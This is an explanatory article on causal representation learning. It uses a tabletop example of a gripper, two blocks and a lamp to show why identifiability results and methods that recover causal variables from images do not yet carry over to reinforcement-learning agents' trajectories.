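# Causal representation learning in reinforcement learning: why it remains an open problem when images have seen more progress

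## What a causal representation is and what a learning agent would use it for

Causal representation learning is the part of machine learning that tries to recover a system's causal variables, and the relations between them, from raw data such as pixels. Researchers who study cause and effect in medicine or economics usually start with their variables already defined, such as a drug's dose and a patient's recovery, whereas a camera records only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) named the discovery of such variables from raw observations as a central problem for both AI and causality.

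Causal representation learning now has proofs and working demonstrations on images. It ought to suit reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and collecting rewards, because an agent can push things and record what happens. Progress there has nonetheless been slower, and a small example scene makes the reasons easier to follow.

### A table with two blocks and a lamp

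Suppose a camera films a table with a robot gripper, a red block and a blue block on it, all lit by a lamp. The gripper can push the red block, and the red block can run into the blue one. The lamp affects how the objects look in the image but not how they move. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) uses nearly the same example, with a goal region instead of a lamp.

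A picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers. If everything moves slowly along one line, four numbers describe the scene: the positions of the gripper (G), the red block (R) and the blue block (B), and the brightness of the lamp (L). These are causal variables, meaning quantities that have causes and effects and that someone could change individually. An unknown function, called the observation map, turns these four numbers into the picture.

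A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. For one tick of the clock on the table it might read:

- next G = f₁(G, motor command, U₁)
- next R = f₂(R, G, U₂)
- next B = f₃(B, R, U₃)
- next L = f₄(L, U₄)

The U terms stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as dust under a block, and the standard definition assumes they are independent of one another. Each equation is a mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here the graph is G → R → B, with L not connected to the others.

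An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its mechanism, from outside the system. Picking up the red block and putting it down at the 10 cm mark is the intervention do(R = 10). The equation for R no longer applies at that moment, but the other three equations are unchanged. Filling the blue block with lead is also an intervention, but it changes the mechanism f₃ rather than setting a position.

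The same system can be described correctly with different sets of variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a resistor in a circuit. An engineer can measure its temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but two physical laws relate these quantities, so only two can vary freely. A description with all four variables and one with only two are both correct, and the choice between them depends on the task.

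### Seeing, doing and imagining

The Pearl causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, orders causal questions into three levels, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. On the table, a question about seeing is where the blue block tends to be in pictures that have the gripper on the left. A question about doing is where the blue block will end up if the gripper moves left now. A question about imagining is where the block would be if a past push had been half as long.

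An action that looks better in observed data can be the worse one to take. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, whose patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment 0 to patients older than 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 only if it is below 0.4 minus some penalty, say 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients received it, while 25% of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone received treatment 1. A program that learned only from the records would therefore pick treatment 1, the worse treatment.

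Imagining how a past event could have gone differently requires more than predicting the effect of an intervention, because the noise must stay as it was in that event. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard calculation in three steps: infer the noise from what happened, change the equation on which the intervention acts, and compute the new outcome. Suppose the red block travels 0.8 times the length of a push, plus noise that averages zero. A 10 cm push moves it 7 cm. The equation predicted 8 cm, so the noise was −1 cm. With a 5 cm push, the block would have moved 4 − 1 = 3 cm. For the corresponding question about doing, how far a 5 cm push moves the block in general, the answer is 4 cm on average, since each new push has new noise. The 7 cm and 3 cm outcomes form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they share the same situation and noise but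 differ in one intervention.

### The agent's side of the table

In reinforcement learning, the state is the full condition of the world at one moment, which for the table means G, R, B and L. An action is a motor command to the gripper. A reward is a number that scores the result, for instance 1 whenever the blue block sits on a marked spot. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the behaviour policy is the one used to choose the actions in the training data. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a step-by-step record of observations, actions and rewards.

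The agent often observes only part of the state. For example, the gripper may hide the blue block, and a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action.

Reinforcement learning starts closer to causality than most machine learning because actions are interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that an agent learning from its own current policy in effect estimates do-probabilities directly. For recorded data, Kori and Russo give conditions under which a prediction of the next state from the state and action describes the effect of *doing* the action. The data must contain the action in the states that matter, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. The clinic data fail the second condition because age influenced both the doctors' prescriptions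 and the patients' recovery. Randomising the actions satisfies that condition, but the agent can still set only its own motor, so it cannot directly perform do(B) or do(L).

### What the variables would be good for

The case for giving an agent causal variables rests largely on what Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the world usually alter only a few causal mechanisms. In their example, a finger moves and a cube falls as a result, which changes only two causal variables but a great many pixels. A change in lighting may alter every pixel.

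If the lamp over the table is dimmed, an agent that acts on raw pixels gets inputs unlike any in its training, while an agent whose policy reads G, R and B but ignores L gets the same inputs as before. If the blue block is filled with lead, only f₃ becomes out of date, so the agent should be able to relearn it from a few pushes and keep using the rest of the model. For a third block of the same kind, the agent could reuse an existing mechanism. A model made of separate mechanisms also helps with planning, at least in principle, because it can predict the results of combinations of actions and positions that never occurred together in training. Schölkopf and colleagues borrow the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's description of thinking as acting in an imagined space.

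An encoding can contain all the information and still lack these benefits if it uses the wrong coordinates. Suppose it stores the sum and the difference of the two block positions, which together determine R and B. If the blue block becomes heavier, the rules for both the sum and the difference change, so the agent has to relearn two mechanisms instead of one. If an encoding mixes many objects together, a single local change could make the whole model inaccurate.

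One objection is that a large enough network, trained on enough interventions, would cope with all this without explicit variables. Schölkopf and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They grant that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do well on tests of generalisation in the short term, but reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data were diverse enough, so the error on an unseen change may be arbitrarily large. That is a good reason to want causal variables, but only experiments on agents can establish whether an agent needs them for good control.

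### Why pictures alone do not settle the variables

Whether anyone can recover the variables is a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. The program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is not negative. Heads comes up 84% of the time both when μ = 1 and σ = 1 and when μ = 2 and σ = 2. No algorithm can tell these two settings apart, however many flips it sees, because both produce the same distribution of flips.

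Researchers allow a learned representation to differ from the true variables in some ways. For example, the red block's position can come first or second in the list, and it can be in centimetres or inches. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the usual target, component-wise recovery, in which each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. A weaker target requires only that the variables be separated into the right groups, for example with the two block positions together in one set of coordinates and the lamp in another.

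The basic obstacle to component-wise recovery already appears with two variables. Measure R and B from their average positions, in units that give each a variance of 1, and suppose that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution independently of each other. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

P = (R − B)/√2 and Q = (R + B)/√2

P and Q each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. P and Q are therefore two independent standard Gaussians, just like R and B. This happens because the joint density, exp(−(R² + B²)/2)/2π, depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation does not change. For example, the scene R = 1, B = 1 becomes P = 0, Q = 1.41, and both descriptions have density 0.059.

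Suppose one network draws pictures from R and B, and a second starts from P and Q, undoes the rotation and then draws the same way. The two networks produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which is right. But they differ causally. Moving the red block alone from 1 to 2 shifts both P and Q by 0.71, and neither P nor Q corresponds to an object the gripper could push.

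Hyvärinen and colleagues review the classical result that independent variables can be recovered from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian, because other distributions lack the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. This result doesn't extend to nonlinear mixtures, such as the images a camera produces. For example, suppose two independent variables are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Transforming each into a standard Gaussian, rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and transforming each back gives a different pair that is also independent and uniform. The point (0.84, 0.84) moves to (0.50, 0.92).

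Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that this is true in general, because there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. The argument builds on a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois, which Hyvärinen and colleagues explain. The construction starts with any two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂. For each case, it records the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, as a fraction between 0 and 1. These ranks are spread evenly whatever the value of x₁, so they are independent of x₁. This means x₁ qualifies as an "independent component", and so would any combination of x₁ and x₂ used in its place.

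*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) restates the result in terms of modern representation learning. It proves that, for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A method trained only on images therefore cannot determine which set of variables is the true one.

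The theorem is about arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) leaves open the possibility that real scenes might have enough structure to steer a network to the right answer. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that better-separated representations let later tasks be learned from fewer examples. This is a reason for caution about the hoped-for benefits to agents, although the study's tasks involved no acting.

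Both impossibility results assume separate, unordered samples and an unrestricted observation map, and dropping either assumption can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs that use the order of samples in time, or an extra observed quantity that shifts the distribution of the hidden variables. Labels also help, and so do counterfactual pairs, since pictures of the table before and after a change to R alone rule out both P and Q. Trajectories are ordered in time and record actions, so the impossibility results do not rule out identifying the hidden variables from them.

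An agent that knows the variables must still learn which ones cause which. Suppose the standard Gaussian variables R and B describe two blocks and have a correlation of 0.6. The equations B = 0.6R + noise and R = 0.6B + noise both fit the data perfectly, so the fit can't determine which block pushes the other. Time order helps if the data record it, because effects do not precede their causes.

### Scoring a recovery

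The experiments use two metrics throughout. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), in the form that *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses, is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true variables, with each coordinate paired with one variable so that the average is as high as possible. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery. The structural Hamming distance, as *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) defines it, is the number of pairs of variables whose edge is missing, extra or reversed in one graph compared with another.

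Both numbers can mislead. P and Q each have a correlation of 0.71 with R and with B, so a representation that completely mixes the two blocks still gets an MCC of 0.71. The MCC can be even higher when the true variables are correlated. Joshi and colleagues built encoders that deliberately mixed the variables, and found MCCs as high as 0.97 when the variables were strongly correlated. Such correlation is normal in a causal system because effects correlate with their causes.

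The graph distance can also understate an error, as *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024) demonstrates with a single reversed edge. In the tabletop example, a learned graph with B → R instead of R → B is wrong about only one of six pairs of variables, but an agent that planned with it would conclude that pushing the red block can never move the blue one.

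## How causal variables are recovered from images, and how far the results reach

Separate, unlabelled pictures of the table are not enough to tell whether the true variables are R and B or P and Q, so every method that recovers causal variables from images uses further information. Researchers have tried pairs of pictures from before and after a change, altered copies of a picture, labels, and separate collections of pictures from different interventions.

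### Pictures from before and after an intervention

Counterfactual pairs have given the most complete recovery so far. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) used pairs of pictures that show one scene before and after an intervention on at most one variable. The learning program receives neither the variables' values nor a label for the one intervened on. The noise is the same in both pictures, except for that variable.

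Suppose the blue block's position B depends on the red block's position R through B = 0.5R + U, where U is the noise. If R = 4 and U = 3, then B = 5. Moving the red block to 8 produces a second picture with B = 7, because U is still 3. Moving the blue block to 10 instead leaves R at 4.

Brehmer and colleagues proved that such pairs identify the variables and the causal graph under certain conditions. The graph must have no loops, the variables must be continuous, and different values must always give different pictures. Each variable must be the target of some interventions, and the interventions must be perfect, meaning that the target's new value does not depend on its usual causes. Someone moving the blue block, for example, has to choose a random place for it without regard to the red one. If two models meet these conditions and produce the same distribution of pairs, they can differ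 only in the order of their variables and the scale of each. In one illustration, a model that numbers a row of stones from the front and records which are standing is equivalent to one that numbers them from the back and records which have fallen.

The proof has three steps, which the two blocks can illustrate.

The first step sorts the pairs by which block was moved. Each pair corresponds to four numbers, the old and new values of R and B. Only three vary freely, because the intervention supplies one new value and the equations fix the other. Moving the blue block leaves R unchanged, while moving the red block leaves B − 0.5R unchanged, so the two kinds of pairs lie on different three-dimensional surfaces in a four-dimensional space. Any rival model that fits the data must have the same surfaces when translated into its own coordinates, so each of its interventions matches exactly one true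 intervention.

This already rules out the rotated coordinates P and Q. In a graph without loops, at least one variable affects no other, and intervening on it changes only one coordinate. But moving either block changes both P and Q, so no pair in the data could come from such an intervention.

The second step shows that each coordinate of the rival model depends on a single true variable. A rival with the coordinates R and D = B − 0.5R passes the first step. Moving the red block changes only R and moving the blue block changes only D, so the two appear unrelated. The second step rules this rival out because the interventions are perfect. If someone puts the blue block at 10, D becomes 8 when the red block is at 4, but 6 when the red block is at 8. The new value of D depends on R, so in the rival model this is not a perfect intervention. The general proof also uses the independence that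 perfect interventions create to establish component-wise recovery.

The third step recovers the arrows. Once the variables are right, moving R in the pairs also moves B, but moving B does not move R, so the arrow runs from R to B. Brehmer and colleagues show that the graphs and mechanisms of any two models that fit the data must match in this way. An earlier theorem by Locatello and others (2020) covered only variables that do not affect one another.

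A proof that assumes unlimited data doesn't guarantee that a network will find the answer in training. Brehmer and colleagues first built a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. They used these numbers as the causal variables and had the network learn an explicit causal graph at the same time. Training tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because the variables and the graph are each hard to learn without the other.

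Their second design, the implicit latent causal model, encodes each picture as noise values instead. For the picture after an intervention, these are the values that would have produced the same scene if nobody had intervened. In the example, putting the blue block at 10 while R = 4 changes the noise value for B from 3 to 8, since 0.5 × 4 + 8 = 10. Moving the red block changes the noise value for R but leaves the one for B at 3, even though the blue block moves too. Only the target's noise value changes, so the network can identify the target by comparing the two encodings. The network also learns a function from the noise values to the causal variables. This function implicitly contains the graph, which a separate program can extract after training.

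Brehmer and colleagues ran their tests on computer-generated images. They took three variables from Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional objects: the object's colour, a spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position. They made six versions with different causal graphs. They created a second dataset, CausalCircuit, by simulating a robot arm that presses touch-sensitive lights in a circuit where one light can turn on another. Their main measure was a disentanglement score, which equals 1 if each learned coordinate carries information about only one true variable.

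The implicit model scored 0.99 on Causal3DIdent and 0.97 on CausalCircuit. ENCO, an existing program for finding causal graphs, then extracted the correct graph in every case. A simpler procedure, which checks how the learned functions depend on the noise values, averaged 0.17 errors per graph on Causal3DIdent and made none on CausalCircuit.

For comparison, Brehmer and colleagues used the same pairs to train a model that treated the variables as unrelated. It identified the intervention target just as accurately, in 98% of cases on Causal3DIdent and all cases on CausalCircuit. But its disentanglement scores were only 0.82 on Causal3DIdent and 0.34 on CausalCircuit, and its graphs for CausalCircuit contained five errors on average. As the rival coordinate D shows, a model can detect every change correctly and still describe the scene in the wrong coordinates.

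On synthetic data without images, generated from linear equations and random graphs, the method worked reliably up to about ten variables and got worse beyond that. It also had trouble separating the lights in CausalCircuit when they could only be on or off. Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "far from practical" because it needs perfect interventions on every variable, and real recordings are unlikely to contain exact before-and-after pairs with the same noise.

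*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) has since made some theoretical progress on discrete variables by giving conditions under which they are identifiable. One of its theorems requires every hidden variable to have at least two measurements that depend on it alone. This is easier to satisfy with many measurements, but if the measurements were single pixels, a lamp that brightens the whole picture would violate it, because every pixel that depended on a block would also depend on the lamp.

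### Altered copies of one picture

Many image-recognition systems train on altered copies of photographs. A program crops a photograph or distorts its colours, and the network learns to give both versions the same encoding. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues interpret the two versions as a counterfactual pair. They divide the variables into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which they can. They allow content to influence style, but not the reverse.

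They prove that this kind of training can recover the content as a group. An encoding that responded to style would differ between the two versions, so making the encodings match removes the style. A network could make them match by giving every picture the same encoding, so the training must also spread out the encodings of different pictures. The best way to do both is to keep all the information about content.

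If the alterations changed only the lamp's brightness, the encoding would contain G, R and B and ignore L. However, it would not separate the two blocks, because the lamp does not affect their sum and difference either.

In tests with data generated from known equations, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the content from the encoding almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the prediction explains) between 0.98 and 1.00. The task was harder with images, which they tested using Causal3DIdent, a dataset they introduced for this study with seven classes of object, such as a teapot and a hare. The score for recognising the class was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.14 with only small crops, but 1.00 with both.

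With small crops, the encoding predicted the background colour perfectly but could not predict the object's position at all. Cropping leaves the background colour unchanged, so the network could match the two versions by colour and ignore the object. When von Kügelgen and colleagues instead changed the variables themselves and rendered the scene again, the class score was 1.00 for every kind of change they tried. Editing a finished picture is a poor substitute for an intervention because it often changes several variables at once. Rotating a picture, for example, changes both where the object is and which way it faces.

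What counts as content also depends on the choice of alteration. With random cropping, position counts as style. That may be fine for naming a teapot, but it would remove the position information a robot needs to push a block. Repeating the experiment on more than a million real photographs of objects moved by a robot arm produced a similar pattern, with some caveats.

### Labels for the variables

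A more direct solution is to train the network with labels for the variables. In *CausalVAE*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on images labelled with the value of every variable they wanted it to represent. In one of their datasets, the angles of a pendulum and a light determine the position and length of a shadow, and each image is labelled with all four values.

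The encoder first produces independent noise terms ε, and a causal layer turns them into variables z by solving z = Aᵀz + ε. The matrix A is the causal graph, with one number for the strength of each arrow. The labels indicate roughly what value each coordinate should have, and they help to fit the graph, because A must also describe how the labels depend on one another.

Yang and colleagues measured how closely each coordinate followed its label on a scale from 0 to 100. CausalVAE scored 95.1 on the pendulum and 83.7 and 92.3 on two sets of labels for real photographs of faces. A version without the labels scored between 11 and 27 across all their datasets. In pictures of interventions generated by the face model, changing the smiling coordinate changed whether the mouth was open, but changing the mouth coordinate did not change the smile.

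These results are on real photographs, but the labels account for most of the performance. A comparison model with the same labels and no causal layer scored 93.8 on the pendulum and 78.8 and 89.8 on the faces, and it did slightly better than CausalVAE on a dataset of flowing water. The causal layer mattered for interventions, whose effects the comparison model often got wrong. But people had already chosen and labelled the variables, so the network did not have to discover them.

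### Separate collections from different interventions

It is often easier to photograph the table many times in normal use, and then many times while someone interferes with the red block, than to produce matching pairs. The two sets of photographs aren't paired, so only their distributions can be compared.

Let R and B again be independent standard Gaussians, and suppose the intervention shifts the average of R from 0 to 1. For any picture, consider how much more common it is in the second collection than in the first. The observation map distorts both distributions in the same way, so its effect cancels in the ratio. The distribution of B is the same in both collections and cancels too. What remains is

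exp(−(R − 1)²/2) / exp(−R²/2) = exp(R − ½).

A classifier trained to predict which collection a picture came from can estimate this ratio without being given any of the variables. The logarithm of the ratio is R − ½, so the classifier has recovered R, apart from a constant. In the rotated coordinates, the same logarithm is (P + Q)/√2 − ½. This depends on both P and Q, so neither can be the variable that the intervention changed.

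If the target has causes of its own, the ratio also depends on them, which makes it more complicated. Theorists have dealt with this by restricting the system or requiring more data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that identifiability typically requires observations from several interventions on the hidden variables.

Buchholz and others (2023) allow a nonlinear observation map but assume linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise and an intervention on each variable. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja and others (2023) instead restrict the observation map to polynomials, and recover the variables up to order, shift and scale if the interventions set them to fixed values. Von Kügelgen and others (2023) do not restrict the mechanisms or the map to a particular formula, but their theorem in general requires two different perfect interventions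 on every variable.

In the table below, the last row describes the method by Buchholz and others.

| Extra information | Source | What it recovers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs with unknown targets | Brehmer and colleagues | Each variable separately, and the causal graph | Continuous variables, the same noise in both pictures, perfect interventions on every variable |
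| Altered copies of each picture | von Kügelgen and colleagues | The content variables as a group | Alterations that never change the content and can change all of the style |
| A label for every variable | Yang and colleagues | Coordinates that follow the labels, and a graph between them | Someone who has chosen and labelled the variables |
| Separate collections, one for each intervention | Buchholz and others | Each variable separately, and the causal graph | Linear mechanisms, Gaussian noise, an intervention on every variable |

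### Tests on harder pictures

Most of these methods first succeeded on data their inventors designed to fit the assumptions. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a more demanding benchmark of 24 rendered scenes, including people in rooms, moving objects, robots and traffic. The scenes have between three and more than a hundred causal variables, and the simulator records their true values.

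On three scenes of simple physical processes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring, a network trained on the true values of the causal variables reached an average mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.99. The images therefore contain the information needed to recover the variables. Four methods trained without those values averaged between 0.26 and 0.58.

The low scores are consistent with the theorems, because the scenes broke the methods' assumptions. The method with the highest MCC uses differences between several conditions, such as different camera views. It requires at least 2n + 1 conditions if n variables change between them, so it would need nine for the four variables on the table, but the scenes had only four views. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views, the MCC clearly rose. Two of the other methods aim to recover only groups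 of variables, and did so well. One had an MCC of 0.43 but an R² of 0.97 for the group.

But someone with real data usually can't check the assumptions, and wrong ones can make the results much worse. When Chen and colleagues gave the best method wrong labels for the conditions, its R² fell to −6.8, below the 0 it would have scored by always guessing the average.

Rendered scenes also lack the imperfections of a real camera. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) therefore uses a physical experiment in a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two polarising filters in between. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. The five causal variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so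 their true values are known.

The picture is simple enough for a small network to imitate convincingly. Gamella and colleagues also trained a network using the true values, and it could reliably read all five variables from new pictures. They then tested three methods, each from a different family, and none consistently recovered the variables.

The method by Buchholz and others failed most clearly. Gamella and colleagues chose the lamp and filter settings to match its assumptions and gave it 10,000 pictures from normal operation and 10,000 from an intervention on each variable. Its MCC was 0.285, and its graphs had an average of 7.6 errors out of ten possible pairs. When they replaced the real pictures with ones from a noise-free simulator with the same settings, the MCC rose to 0.891 and the number of errors fell to two. The method assumes that the same variables always give exactly the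 same picture, and the small variations caused by the lamp's flicker and the camera's noise were apparently enough to make the recovery fail.

The other failures are harder to explain. One method looks for the variables that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the pictures and light-sensor readings, but not the filter angles from the pictures and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading is almost identical to the angle. The image encoder had missed the angles. A third method, CITRIS, uses sequences in time and a record of which variable each intervention targeted. The R² between its coordinates and the variables they were meant to match averaged 0.09. Both methods did about as badly on the simulated pictures, so camera noise cannot be the main reason.

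Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good training settings, repeated the original experiments and asked some of the methods' inventors for help, but they could not rule out that other networks or more data would have worked. Their test covers only the observation map, since they generated the causal relations between the variables artificially. They also did not test the implicit model by Brehmer and colleagues. The experiment is still strong evidence that methods backed by theorems can fail on a real system much simpler than a kitchen or a street.

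### When only some things can be held still

When a robot opens a drawer in a kitchen, it can leave the other objects where they are, but the light, the camera's position and the parts of the scene behind its arm may still change. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Triplet*, call pairs of pictures taken before and after such an action "actionable counterfactuals". Only the objects that the robot can handle behave as they would in a counterfactual pair. Liu and colleagues point out that the changes elsewhere in the scene break the assumptions behind the identifiability proofs for pairs.

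Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains 100,000 simulated pairs of pictures, covering seven actions on 24 types of object, and 2,632 real pairs from videos of people in kitchens. The task is to name the action from the two pictures. They tested on objects, or combinations of action and object, that were absent from training. The benchmark therefore measures whether an encoding helps a program recognise interventions in unfamiliar situations, but does not directly measure whether the encoding contains the true causal variables.

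In simulated pictures of one object, an ordinary network classified 96% of actions correctly for combinations of object and action it had seen in training, but only 36% for new combinations. The network had partly learned to infer the action from the object, and its encoding of the action was enough to identify the object in about 87% of cases. Liu and colleagues then trained the network so that only a few coordinates of its representation changed between the pictures before and after an action. This raised accuracy on new combinations to 47%. The result supports the idea that an action usually changes few variables, but the training required labels for which coordinates each action should affect.

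In simulated scenes with many objects, an ordinary network got 30% right for unfamiliar types of object. Giving it the true outline of the object that changed raised this to 42%. When the program had to divide the scene into objects by itself, the best result was 21%. Comparing this with the ordinary network's 30% is somewhat unfair, because Liu and colleagues adjusted that network during training but kept the object-finding part fixed. Still, the results suggest that knowing the objects helps and that finding them was the harder part. On real kitchen pictures, the best method got 52% right for familiar types of object and 27% for unfamiliar ones.

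More recent work has improved these numbers considerably. In *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, Alimisis and Diou (2025) encode both pictures and subtract the first encoding from the second. Whatever stayed the same should largely cancel, so the difference should describe only the action. They also train the network to produce similar differences for the same action on different objects, and to make most coordinates of the difference zero.

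The table compares their best results with the best earlier results by Liu and colleagues that did not use the true outlines of objects.

| Test | Best result in Liu and colleagues | Best result in Alimisis and Diou |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated object, new combinations | 47% | 95% |
| One simulated object, unfamiliar types | 54% | 75% |
| Many simulated objects, unfamiliar types | 30% | 48% |
| Real kitchens, unfamiliar types | 27% | 34% |

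On scenes with many simulated objects, the new method outperformed the earlier network that had the true outlines. Much of the gain comes from subtracting the encodings. For one simulated object of an unfamiliar type, the ordinary approach with a comparable pretrained network got 47% right. Subtraction raised this to 67%, and the additional training goals raised it to 75%.

Alimisis and Diou also found that opposite actions, such as opening and closing, had exactly opposite differences. They see this as a sign that the network discovered how the actions relate, but the design probably contributes, since swapping the two pictures always reverses the sign of the difference.

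Alimisis and Diou's method learns from action labels and represents the changes without establishing what the variables are. An agent could know that a drawer has opened without having a separate coordinate for how far it has opened. They also say that accuracy on real pictures is still too low for practical use.

### What counts as progress on images

Newer work on real images continues to separate broad groups of variables. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes whether an encoding is consistent across training runs from whether it matches the true variables. The first property does not guarantee the second, though researchers often treat them as one. The paper proves that, under further assumptions about how the data arise, a simple method for finding independent components can turn a consistent encoding into one that matches the true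 variables.

In its real-image experiment, this method separated biological differences from batch effects in the features of a large network for microscope pictures of cells. Batch effects are differences in how a laboratory prepared and photographed the samples. The network then generalised much better to new data. This is a useful result at a realistic scale, but it resembles separating content from style more than recovering each block's position, and it does not provide a causal graph.

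Progress on real pictures is also hard to measure because suitable data is scarce. Calculating an MCC requires the true value of every variable, and ordinary photographs do not include these values. For this reason, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* still used the rendered scenes of CausalVerse for its experiments in 2026. The light tunnel is a rare source of real pictures with known causes, and the methods did badly on them.

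Research on images is therefore ahead in theory, because several proofs now show which extra information is enough to recover causal variables. In practice, networks can recover a handful of continuous variables and their graph from rendered pictures if the data fit the assumptions. Results on real photographs are more modest so far, and mostly involve groups of variables, categories of action or variables that people have already labelled. The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 for separate variables came from simulators that could render the same scene twice, with the same noise and a single intervention.

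## Why an agent's trajectory contains no counterfactual pairs

When a robot films its own work, the pictures from before and after each action differ by more than the action's effects, because other things on the table also change in the time between them. The pictures are therefore not counterfactual pairs like those Brehmer and colleagues used, although they look similar.

In the earlier example, a 10 cm push moved the red block 7 cm because the noise was −1 cm. Suppose the red block started 2 cm from the blue one, so it pushed the blue block for the last 5 cm. The blue block then slid 1 cm further on a smooth patch, and the lamp dimmed by 3 units. A counterfactual pair would also require a picture of that same later moment after a different push, say 5 cm, with the same friction and flicker.

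| Variable | Recorded change, 10 cm push | Unrecorded change, 5 cm push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | +10 | +5 | 5 |
| Red block | +7 | +3 | 4 |
| Blue block | +6 | +2 | 4 |
| Lamp | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The last column contains only effects of the longer push. The lamp's dimming cancels because it happens in both cases. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise points out that if two trajectories share the same randomness, any difference in their total reward comes from the action. But the agent has only the column of recorded changes, which combines the effects of the push with those of the friction, the smooth patch and the flicker.

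### The assumptions, one by one

The proof for counterfactual pairs requires the same noise in both images. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) write the standard model of reinforcement learning as a structural causal model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and a noise term. Each step has its own independent noise term, so consecutive frames do not share their noise.

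This undermines the proof from the start. In the earlier example with B = 0.5R + U, each pair consisted of four numbers, of which only three could vary freely, so the pairs could be sorted by which block had been moved. Now suppose the red block moves from 4 to 8 while U changes from 3 to 4. The blue block then goes from 5 to 8 instead of 7, exactly as if someone had moved both blocks by hand. With fresh noise, all four numbers vary freely, and the pairs no longer lie on the surfaces that separated the two kinds. If the noise is small, they still lie close to those surfaces, but Brehmer and colleagues leave open whether this approximation is useful for real recordings.

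The proof also allows an intervention on at most one variable per pair. A robot arm usually moves several joints at once, and its cable may brush the blue block while its finger pushes the red one. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* that an agent can intervene on the state through its actions, but nothing guarantees that an action affects only one variable.

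Interventions must also be perfect, meaning that the variable's new value does not depend on its usual causes. A push is not perfect, because the red block's new position depends on its old one. Brehmer and colleagues call this requirement "arguably the biggest mismatch" with many real systems. Their counterexample, adapted to the table, is a robot that always puts the blue block at a random distance from the red one, instead of at a random place on the table. The new distance B − R then does not depend on R, so a model with the variables R and B − R fits the pairs just as well as one with R and B.

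Every variable must be the target of some interventions, but the agent's motor directly sets only the gripper. The blocks move as a consequence, and the lamp does not respond at all. Brehmer and colleagues mention that intervening on only some of the variables can still identify some of them, since interventions on effects can help to identify their causes. The gripper is at the start of the chain G → R → B, so intervening on it cannot help in this way.

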